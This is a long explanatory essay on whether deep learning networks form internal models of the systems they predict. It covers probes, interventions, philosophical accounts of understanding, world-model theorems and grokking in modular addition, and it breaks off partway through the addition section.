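# Do deep learning models understand the systems they model? Internal models, signal and noise, and self-correction

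## How a network learns a system, and how researchers look inside it

Deep learning is a family of methods for making computer programs from data. Engineers choose a very general mathematical function, called a neural network, and adjust the numbers in it until its outputs match a large set of examples, rather than writing down the rules of the task themselves. These networks now forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins, play board games and write prose. Each predicts something outside itself, such as the atmosphere, a game or the world that text describes. Philosophers call this the target system.

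A network that predicts well may have learned how the target system works, or it may have learned only enough regularities to do well on inputs like its training examples. Researchers have long disagreed about which is more common. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, recalls a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The disagreement is partly about the word "understand", which philosophers define in several ways, and partly about what happens inside the network, which experimenters can examine.

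### An adjustable function

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. An image goes in as the brightness of each pixel, and out comes, say, the probability that it shows a cat. On the way the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of weights, adds a constant to each result and, in the most common design, replaces every negative value with zero. In symbols, a layer turns the list h into

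h′ = max(0, Wh + b),

where W is the grid of weights and b the list of constants. The weights and constants of all the layers together are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions. The intermediate lists h are its activations. Parameters stay fixed once training is over, while activations change with every input, so anyone who wants to know what a network has worked out about one particular input has to look at the activations.

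Training usually starts from random parameters. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that error. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with the next examples. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a network of about 700 parameters on 262,144 points from a mathematical landscape with a peak in the middle and a crater to one side. After 4,000 passes through the data, the network had an approximate copy of the landscape, made entirely of flat facets joined at their edges. The training procedure contains no instructions about peaks or craters, and any parameter setting that makes the error small enough is acceptable.

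Language models learn by next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. The error is large when the token that did come next had a low probability. This training needs no human labels, because the correct answer is the next token in the text. The same method works on any other record that can be written as a sequence, such as the moves of a game.

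Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer keeps a list of activations for every token, and at each layer a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens' lists into each token's list. Each layer adds its result to the existing activations, so what an early layer computes can stay there for later layers to use.

### Memorisation, generalisation and inputs of a new kind

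Training only reduces the error, so it can produce very different solutions. Freeborn describes a small experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a network to return whatever number it received, such as 8 for 8. All the training examples were even numbers. The network then gave correct answers for nearby even numbers and nonsense for odd ones.

A network could get the training examples right by memorising them. If it had stored only 2, 4 and 8, it would have no answer for 6. Marcus's network did more than memorise, since it was also correct on inputs that were not in the training data. Researchers call this generalisation. Odd numbers, though, differ in kind from everything the network trained on, so researchers call them "out of distribution".

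Writing the numbers in binary shows how a network could fail in this way. Every even number ends in 0, so the examples fit the rule "copy all the digits" and the rule "copy all the digits but the last, then write 0" equally well. When several rules fit the data, the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to find.

Engineers normally guard against memorisation by testing the network on held-back data. That would detect a network that had only stored its examples, but not one that had learned the rule of putting a 0 at the end of everything, because the held-back even numbers fit that rule too.

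Mitchell collects cases of the same problem in larger networks. One network, trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, treated a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy because the training photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. Another was very good at Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bats a ball at a wall of bricks, but lost that skill when researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels. Both networks relied on heuristics, which are local rules that work on many familiar inputs but don't follow from how the system works.

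### Models in the head and models for sale

The usual candidate for what a network might learn beyond a collection of heuristics is a world model, an idea that predates artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and can try out actions on the model before taking them. For example, an engineer can know that a bridge will bear a train without building and testing the bridge. On Craik's account, the engineer translates the physical process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge.

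For Craik, a model is something that works in the same way as the thing it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely matched the height of the tide. Craik added that any such model is bound to break down somewhere, since it is not the thing itself.

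Early AI researchers built models of this sort by hand. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, could answer questions about toy blocks on a table, but that nobody could scale hand-built models up to realistic settings. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models altogether. Deep learning revived the idea, because a network might form such a model in training without anyone designing it.

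In a neural network, a world model is an internal representation of the target system's state, and of how that state changes, which the network uses to produce its outputs. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes conditions that rule out trivial cases. They cover the representation of states and leave changes of state to later work. A simple mapping, typically a linear one, must lead from the network's activations to the state of the world. No equally simple mapping may lead there from the input, because then the data already contained the model and the network did not have to build it. The state also must not be just as easy to read from the output, because then the task itself forced the network to represent it. For the model to count as causal, it must affect the network's output. Perfect accuracy is not one of the conditions.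 A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, but it would be unhelpful to say that the table models the game.

Models also differ in the questions they can be used to answer. Mitchell describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as the example. A lookup table holds fixed answers to fixed queries. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, which has moving parts, shows where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. A simulator that includes gravity is needed to find out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

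"World model" has a different sense in industry. That sense goes back to work on agents such as *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network to model an agent's environment and then a small one to choose actions using that model. The engineers in such a project know where the model is because they built it as a separate part. Companies have since used the name for products that generate video or train robots. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for instance, produces up to a minute of video from a few images and supplies simulated scenes for robotics. The company's co-founder Fei-Fei Li sorts these products by whether they output pixels for people to look at, physical states for programs to compute on, or actions for an agent to take. She also describes "world model" as one of the most overloaded terms in AI, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground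 for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). A product with that label may not contain a world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, and someone would have to examine its activations to find out.

### Probes and interventions

One of the two main tools for looking inside a network is the probe, a small separate classifier trained to read a given fact from the network's activations. Researchers run many inputs through the network and record the activations at one layer. They label each record with the fact of interest, such as whether a word is a noun or a square is occupied, then train the classifier on some of the records and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied linear probes layer by layer and found that the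 categories a network was learning to distinguish became steadily easier to separate with depth. Later probes have recovered much that is not explicit in a network's predictions, including the grammatical tree of a sentence, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes.

An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues take their worked example from a network that Alec Radford and two co-workers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron in it, a single number among the activations, tracked whether the review was favourable as well as the best sentiment classifiers of the time did. Radford's team found this by reading the activations, then intervened by holding the neuron at a fixed value while the network wrote. The network produced negative reviews when the neuron was held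 at zero and positive ones when it was held at one.

A probe may read a fact from activations that the rest of the network doesn't depend on, so its success does not establish that the network uses the fact. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which this happened. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data in which some linguistic property was the same in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Elazar and colleagues removed information such as parts of speech from a language model's activations, and found that removing a property that was easy to probe for could make little difference to the model's predictions. In other cases, the information a probe finds can affect the model's output. When Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's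 activations, the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects.

Another problem is that a very flexible probe may compute the answer itself. If the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from them, including tasks the network never learned. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of a language model called ELMo. They also assigned a random label to every word in the vocabulary and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. The network cannot have learned the random labels, so any success in predicting them comes from the probe. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, while a linear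 probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The flexible probe did only 0.1 percentage points better on the real task, and its high score was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many random labels, so a probing result means little without a control of this kind.

Interventions come in several forms. To remove a fact, researchers can take the direction w along which a linear probe reads it and subtract from the activations h whatever lies along that direction:

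h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Researchers can also transplant a component's activity. They record it while the network processes an input with the property, then insert it while the network processes an input without the property. If the output shifts towards the property, the network was using the information the component carries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends probes for generating hypotheses and interventions for testing them, but notes that interventions can mislead too. If removing a component leaves the output unchanged, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. If removing it does damage, the removal may have disrupted something else as well. A change in the predicted direction, as with the sentiment neuron, is much stronger evidence than a general loss of accuracy.

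### Four questions

Researchers have used these instruments, along with plain performance tests, on networks trained on very different target systems. Four questions apply in each case, though the evidence seldom covers all four.

1. Is there structure inside the network that matches the target system, and does the network use it?
2. Does the network's competence reach beyond the training data, and in particular to inputs that are out of distribution?
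3. Does the network separate signal from noise? Signal is the part of the data that recurs in new data from the same system. Noise is the part that does not, such as a wrong label on a photograph.
4. Does anything in the network register its own errors, for instance an activation that differs between right answers and wrong ones?

Understanding might help a network deal with noisy data and its own errors, because a network with a model of its target system has something to check data points and outputs against. A network that has stored only examples, or heuristics that each cover a few cases, has much less to check against when a label is wrong or its own answer is impossible.

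## What would count as understanding

People who disagree about whether a network understands its target system often accept the same experimental results. They disagree about whether having a model of the world, or being able to predict it, counts as understanding. Four positions are common, and each leads to different expectations about what researchers will find inside a network.

### Form is not meaning

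The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is the best-known argument that running a program cannot amount to understanding. A man who speaks English but no Chinese sits in a room with a huge rule book. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He finds the matching shapes in the book, follows its instructions and passes out other Chinese writing. The book is so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the man still understands no Chinese. A computer also handles symbols by their shape according to rules, so Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program.

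In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands, but is very good at statistics, taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it never learned what "bear" and "stick" refer to. Bender and Koller call the signals on the cable form. They define meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system that learns from form alone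 cannot learn meaning. A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined the slogan for this view, "stochastic parrot", to describe a language model as a system that strings words together by their probabilities without reference to what they mean.

The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one component, and the system that might understand Chinese is the man together with the book. Freeborn points out that an intelligence service could likewise understand a war that none of its clerks understands, because the relevant model is spread across files and people. Searle answered by having the man memorise the book and work outdoors. The entire system is then inside him, and he still doesn't know what the characters mean. Defenders of the reply say that he would then contain a second system whose knowledge he cannot reach, and from there both sides tend to rely on intuition.

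The thought experiment also doesn't specify what the rule book contains. A book with a stored reply to every possible conversation would be a lookup table, like the "Blockhead" that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, and would be too big to fit in any room. A book of manageable size would need more economical instructions, and some of them might be for keeping track of who was talking about what. Searle meant his argument to cover both kinds of book. For someone studying a neural network, though, the main question is which kind the network resembles, and probes and interventions can help answer it.

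Another reply draws on philosophical accounts of what makes an internal state, in a brain or a machine, be about something. On covariation accounts, a state is about a bridge if it varies reliably with the presence of the bridge and the system can exploit that fact. Other philosophers add that the state must have been selected, by evolution or by learning, to track bridges, so that responding to something else counts as an error. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply these ideas to a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to some property of the input. This one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in images, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was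 present. The researchers then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked the model about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The feature both varied with its subject and affected what the model wrote, as accounts based on causal role require.

Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller could answer that the feature tracks mentions of the bridge, which are only more form. That answer is weaker for Claude 3 Sonnet, because the feature also responds to images of the bridge. The octopus argument includes a prediction that a system trained on form will fail once a situation is new enough, which experiments can test. The octopus does badly partly because two islanders' small talk contains little about bears, whereas a language model's training text contains a great deal about them. The argument also includes a definition that ties meaning to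 what speakers intend, which no experiment on activations could refute. Someone who holds this definition can accept that a network has a perfect internal model and still deny that it understands language.

Freeborn suggests first asking whether a language model understands language as a system, then whether that gives it any understanding of the world. These questions need different evidence. Networks that predict a game or the weather are easier to study because the target system is well defined.

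### An ability that comes in degrees

Freeborn's own account treats understanding as a relation between an agent and a particular property of a target system. The agent can be a person, a machine or an organisation. It understands the property insofar as it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an internal model that is adequate for predicting the property. The model may idealise or distort other things.
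2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Bridge principles connect the terms of the model to the target system. In a neural network these include the fixed steps that turn a situation into input numbers and output numbers into a claim.
4. The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

A network trained on a doughnut shape shows how the conditions work. Freeborn used the function

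F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.7²,

which equals zero exactly on the surface of a doughnut, and trained a network of 4,481 parameters to predict its value at points in a cube of space. Each training example gave the value at one point, and none of them mentioned a hole. When a program extracted the surface on which the trained network's output was zero, it was a single closed surface with exactly one hole. The learned function is the internal model. The bridge principles are the conventions that treat the inputs as positions and zero as the surface, and the derivation is the procedure that extracts the surface and counts the holes.

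The second condition needs a test, because a system that has memorised its examples can also predict correctly. Freeborn proposes changing features that have no bearing on the property being predicted, such as the lighting in a photograph of a cat, and checking that the prediction stays the same. A further test is whether the model is shorter than a list of the examples, since regularities allow compression. Systems can pass both tests to different degrees, and understanding also comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could predict the position of Mars a short time ahead from his tables of observations. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a gravitational force.

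Freeborn also distinguishes three kinds of understanding. Structural understanding requires relations in the model to match relations in the target system. A student who describes a sample of decaying barium with the equation dN/dt = −λN has it, because the rate of decay depends on the number of remaining nuclei both in the equation and, on average, in the sample. Reductive understanding requires deriving the property from something more fundamental, as Newton did with the ellipse. Causal understanding requires the model to represent P(p | do(X = x)), the probability of p when someone intervenes to set X to x, as well as P(p | X = x), the probability of p when X happens to be x. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers had learned only the second probability, since laying a ruler next to a mole does not make it malignant.

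Beckmann and Queloz propose three tiers of understanding in language models and link each to something researchers can look for inside a network. Conceptual understanding means having features that each represent one thing across its many appearances, like the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces a collection of separate facts with a compact mechanism that produces them all. Models that reach a higher tier still use cruder methods, and a single model may retrieve one answer from memory and work out another. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task rather than assigning the whole model to a tier.

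The most serious objection to this approach is that it is too generous. Kelvin's tide predictor contains an adequate model of the tide. It stores no past tides, its dials have fixed meanings, and turning the crank derives the height of the water. It seems to meet all four of Freeborn's conditions, yet hardly anyone would say that it understands tides. The doughnut example raises a similar worry, because a separate program counted the hole, not the network. Freeborn allows such programs as part of the agent if they are fixed in advance and run automatically, and says that the account is not an analysis of the everyday word "understanding". On that basis, one can accept that the tide predictor has a little understanding, limited to one property of one system.

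That answer is consistent, but it means the account cannot refute Searle. The account assumes that physical states can be about things, and Searle doubted that a program alone could ever make them so. Researchers can still use it to measure how much of a target system a network has captured, and over what range of conditions, whatever they call the result.

### Understanding in patches

Freeborn argues that networks can understand, but that their understanding is usually fragmented. In the ideal of scientific understanding to which Freeborn compares them, a few explicit principles, derived from something more basic, cover many phenomena. The "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems often track real regularities but fall short of this ideal in predictable ways. Their internal variables tend not to match the natural variables of the target system. They rely on proxies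 that happen to work in the training data. A small change to an input can move it into a different locally fitted region and abruptly change the output, even though nothing important in the target system has changed.

Freeborn illustrates the difference with two systems trained on Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It reproduced the observations and captured the planet's periodic backward loops, but it contained only two curves, not an orbit. In the other, the learned numbers had to describe an ellipse around the Sun, and fixed geometry converted the ellipse into positions in the sky. That system found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. But Freeborn specified in advance that the orbit was an ellipse, so training only had to find which one.

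There are reasons to expect a network to learn a patchwork of local rules. A flexible network can fit its data in many ways, most of them incoherent. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it is likely to reach rules that work locally before it reaches a general one. Once the error is low, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise those rules, unless it also penalises complexity. Freeborn borrows a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a hypothesis "monstrous" when it joins unrelated claims, so that evidence for one part lends no support to the rest. Newton's theory is not monstrous, because observations of cannonballs support what it implies about planets. If a network is monstrous, a good score on a thousand tested inputs is poor evidence that it will do well on an input of another kind.

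In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues made a related argument, which they call the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They propose that ordinary training can split one ability into disconnected, redundant pieces and tangle each piece up with unrelated abilities. They compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The other was trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture. The two outputs were almost identical, but changing single weights in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the trained network just warped the picture. Tests of the output could not have revealed this difference. These networks were tiny, however, and extending the hypothesis to large models is conjecture.

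One reply is that people also rely on patchy methods, and Freeborn largely agrees. A physicist catching a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon. If this sort of skill counts as understanding in a person, patchiness alone can't rule out understanding in a network. Another reply is that a representation may look scrambled only because the researcher is probing for the wrong variables. Researchers have to settle this network by network. A hypothesis about what "often" happens is also hard to refute, since a single network with one unified method doesn't contradict it. Researchers also choose which networks to study partly because they are tractable, so a handful of cases can show what leads to patches but not how common they are.

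### A correct model may still miss the point

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that a network with a complete and accurate world model could still lack something people mean by understanding. Its main example is a computer made of dominoes, which Douglas Hofstadter imagined in 2007. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so chains of them can carry signals, branch, join and run in loops. The computer tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. Loops then check one possible divisor after another. If any divisor divides 641, a signal runs down a "divisor stretch"; otherwise, a signal runs down a "prime stretch".

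With a model that tracks each domino, we can explain why a certain domino on the divisor stretch never fell by pointing out that its neighbour never fell, and neither did the neighbour's neighbour. Ultimately, the explanation is that the motion set off by the first domino never reached this one. That is true, but it leaves out the useful fact that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that no amount of tracking dominoes would supply the concept of primality, and that someone without that concept doesn't understand the machine's behaviour.

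A child who has never heard of prime numbers would give the same answers as the simulation. So would an engineer who had only the wiring plan and no idea what the machine was for. Both would understand the dominoes but not the computation, so the example shows a difference between two things one might understand rather than between people and machines. Gupta and Pruthi's other examples also rule out many people. One is the mathematician Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are sums of two squares, which many mathematicians can check easily but struggle to understand. Another is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that someone who can picture electrons jumping between orbits has not understood the theory unless they know that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain the sharp lines in the light atoms emit. By that standard,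 a large share of people who passed school chemistry never understood the model. It is reasonable to want a machine to meet this standard, but calling it "human-level" is misleading because it describes experts at their best.

The obvious reply is to let the world model contain more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this, objecting that if defenders can add any state they like whenever the framework fails, nothing could count against it, and all the explanation comes from the added states. This is a good objection to the general thesis that understanding just is having a world model, but it has less force against a claim about a particular network. Researchers could train a network to predict the dominoes, probe it for divisibility, and then alter that activation to see whether the predicted dominoes change to match. The attempt might fail, so the claim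 can be refuted. It might also succeed, since checking 641 for divisors takes far less computation than simulating every domino.

Understanding a proof is harder to explain with a world model, because knowing why a step belongs in an argument does not obviously correspond to a state of any system. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, and not only that each is valid. AI systems have proved long-open theorems, which is some evidence that they can understand this, because it is difficult to find a long proof with no sense of where it is going. Gupta and Pruthi argue against the idea that a world model would be sufficient for understanding, but they don't deny that AI models could understand.

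### Does good performance require a world model?

If nothing can predict or control a system well without a model of it, then any network that does either well must contain one. This argument would make much of the experimental work unnecessary, and two theorems seem to support it.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the earlier theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setting a regulator responds to the state S of a system with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as uniform as possible, which means minimising the entropy

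H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

If an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, those responses must all lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, the regulator could make the outcome more uniform by always using one of them. It can therefore drop all but one and do equally well. So the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way, which gives a mapping from S to R, and this mapping is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

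The result is much weaker than the title. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees also responds the same way whenever the temperature is the same. The theorem assumes that the regulator has access to the state, so the regulator doesn't need to represent it internally. The proof also doesn't involve predicting what the system will do next.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something stronger. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability P that an action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent sees the full state, chooses its actions without randomness, and can take on goals made of several steps, such as "reach the store room, then the office", or alternatives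 between such sequences. Its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, on every goal of up to n steps. Given all this, anyone who can query the agent can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens on a fraction P of attempts. The robot can choose between two goals: raise its left arm and then have the door open at most 70 times in 100 attempts, or raise its right arm and then have it open more than 70 times. If the robot is good at achieving goals, the arm it raises shows which result is more likely. If we repeat this with other thresholds, the robot switches arms at a threshold close to 100P, so we can estimate P from its choices even though it never reports a probability.

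The formula also shows how accurate the model must be. For an event with a probability of one half, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 yields an estimate within about 0.075. Longer goals tighten the bound even for a poor agent. With δ = 0.9 and n = 10,001, the estimate is within about 0.022. But if P is 0.001, the first agent's estimate could be off by almost 0.005, more than four times the true value, so a capable agent can be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model, even if it is optimal, because it can pick the action most likely to work without representing how likely that is.

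*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that two of the assumptions are unnecessary by extending the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate but can't remove it. The extended theorem also requires a much less general agent. Goals with just two alternative sequences are enough, whereas the original proof uses goals that combine an enormous number of them.

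These results count against the view, which Rodney Brooks once defended, that a general agent could do without a world model, but they leave most questions about trained networks open. The theorem assumes an agent that is competent at many kinds of goals that take many steps. Good scores on familiar tasks don't establish that competence, so we need experiments to find out whether a network has it. Many of the networks in question don't pursue goals at all. A weather network, for example, directly predicts tomorrow's weather from today's, and the theorem doesn't explain how.

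A model that someone can extract from an agent's choices may also not be one that the agent uses. Richens and colleagues recover the model with an algorithm that queries the agent from outside. They show that the agent's behaviour as a whole contains the information, but not that any activation stands for the state of the door. On Freeborn's account, an analysis that only the investigator carries out doesn't count as the agent's own derivation.

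### When training finds the true variables

A network could also hold all the information about a target system in variables that correspond to nothing in that system. Mathematicians have long known that data alone may not prevent this. Suppose two hidden quantities, u and v, are independent and follow the same Gaussian distribution (bell curve) with mean zero. Then (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 are also independent and follow that distribution. A network that learned the second pair would account for the data just as well as one that learned u and v.

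Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, asked whether a preference for simplicity could decide between solutions that fit the data equally well. They write every variable as a string of 1s and −1s, since computers store everything as bits. Any function of such a string is a weighted sum of products of its entries, and the function's degree is the largest number of entries multiplied together in any one product. A network with a low-degree bias picks the solution whose parts have the smallest total degree. For one task, this bias never favours finding the hidden variables first, because going straight from data to answer has a total degree that is no higher. With many tasks, finding them first can give a lower total, because the tasks share that step and its degree is counted only once.

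Even then, the result depends on how likely each task is. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every possible task is equally likely, all adequate representations are equally complex on average, so the true variables have no advantage. If simpler tasks are even slightly more common, the simplest solution recovers the true variables as the number of tasks grows without limit, though their order and signs may differ. The proof requires a small chance that a task is to predict one of these hidden variables directly.

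How well a network extrapolates depends partly on its design. Networks built from the usual units, which replace negative values with zero, can fit a curve such as x³ closely inside the training range but fail badly outside it, because the simplest fit they can build is not x³. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of those units with ones that compute x or x², and the networks extrapolated much better. A similar change helped a transformer predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects at unfamiliar speeds and sizes, even though both versions had almost no error on the training data.

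Another route depends on how the data vary over time. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied a method that trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to related views, such as nearby frames of a video, while keeping the descriptions spread out in a Gaussian cloud. They assume that the hidden variables z are independent and Gaussian and change from one view to the next by

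z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much carries over. Under these conditions the best possible description is a rotation of the true variables. The reason is that distortion costs predictability. A description that is linear in z has a correlation of ρ between the two views, while a quadratic one has only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. At ρ = 0.9 those are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73, so any bending of the variables makes the two views agree less. Klindt and colleagues also proved the converse: among worlds whose hidden variables are independent and change by a stable process with added noise, the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian.

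They tested this on pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian process, a linear map between the angles and the network's description accounted for up to 95% of the variance. When the pictures came from a controller moving the arm towards targets, a linear map from the angles accounted for at most half of the variance in the description. With consecutive frames, the description preserved much of one joint's angle, but a linear map could recover essentially nothing about the other's. The arm and the way they rendered it were the same in both conditions. The controller's movements broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian assumption, but it suggests that what a network recovers can depend on how someone sampled the system.

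A rotation can mix variables that people would want to keep apart. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. A linear probe could read the cup's position from a rotated description, because a weighted sum can undo a rotation. Changing one learned variable, however, might move both the cup and the knife. Zheng and colleagues proved that the individual variables can be recovered if no two of them affect exactly the same set of observations and their effects don't cancel. Their method searches for the rotation in which the observations depend on as few variables as possible.

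All these proofs concern the best solution in an idealised setting, often with unlimited data or tasks. They establish that training can find the true variables, and that it can score well without finding them. Which of the two happened in a given network is a matter for probes, interventions and unfamiliar inputs, and the four positions suggest different results:

- If form is not meaning, networks that learn only from records of a system should cope with familiar cases and fail when a situation is new enough. Supporters of the stricter version, who define meaning by intention or deny that programs can have it, would not change their minds if an internal model turned up.
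- If understanding is an ability that comes in degrees, some networks should contain a state of the target system that affects their outputs, and those with better models should go on working further from their training data.
- If networks understand in patches, high average scores should coexist with abrupt failures, and interventions should reveal many local rules. Single general methods should be rare, and should appear mainly where the system is simple or the training penalises complexity.
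- If a correct world model is not enough, a network could pass every probe and intervention and still lack the concept that explains the system's behaviour. Most experiments look for states, so they will seldom test this directly.

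## Addition: an exact method in a small network, a mixture of methods in a large one

Addition is a convenient first case because researchers know the rule exactly and can check every answer. The easiest version to study is modular addition, which works like a clock. Seven hours after 8 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12. Addition modulo 113 uses a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so the full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. A network that sees part of this table could memorize those entries, or learn the rule and use it to work out the rest.

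### Generalisation long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on parts of such tables and tested them on the missing entries. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes before 6. One network, trained on half the table for division modulo 97, got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half it did little better than chance for about 100,000 steps, so anyone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded, correctly, that it had only memorised so far. It then improved, and after nearly a million steps it was almost perfect on that half as well. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking".

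Grokking depends on the task and on the amount of data. On a table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training entries but did not generalise within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. On another table, when the networks trained on between a quarter and a third of the entries, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual set-up.

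### Adding with angles

What does a network compute once it has grokked? Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took one apart to find out. It was a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. It memorised those sums quickly and reached nearly 100% on the rest after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Its method has four steps:

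1. Turn each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Counting from 0 to 113 then goes round the circle k times.
2. Add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). A third identity makes this a weighted sum of the two results from step 2, with weights cos(wc) and sin(wc) that the network can store as parameters. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.
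4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the candidate with the highest total.

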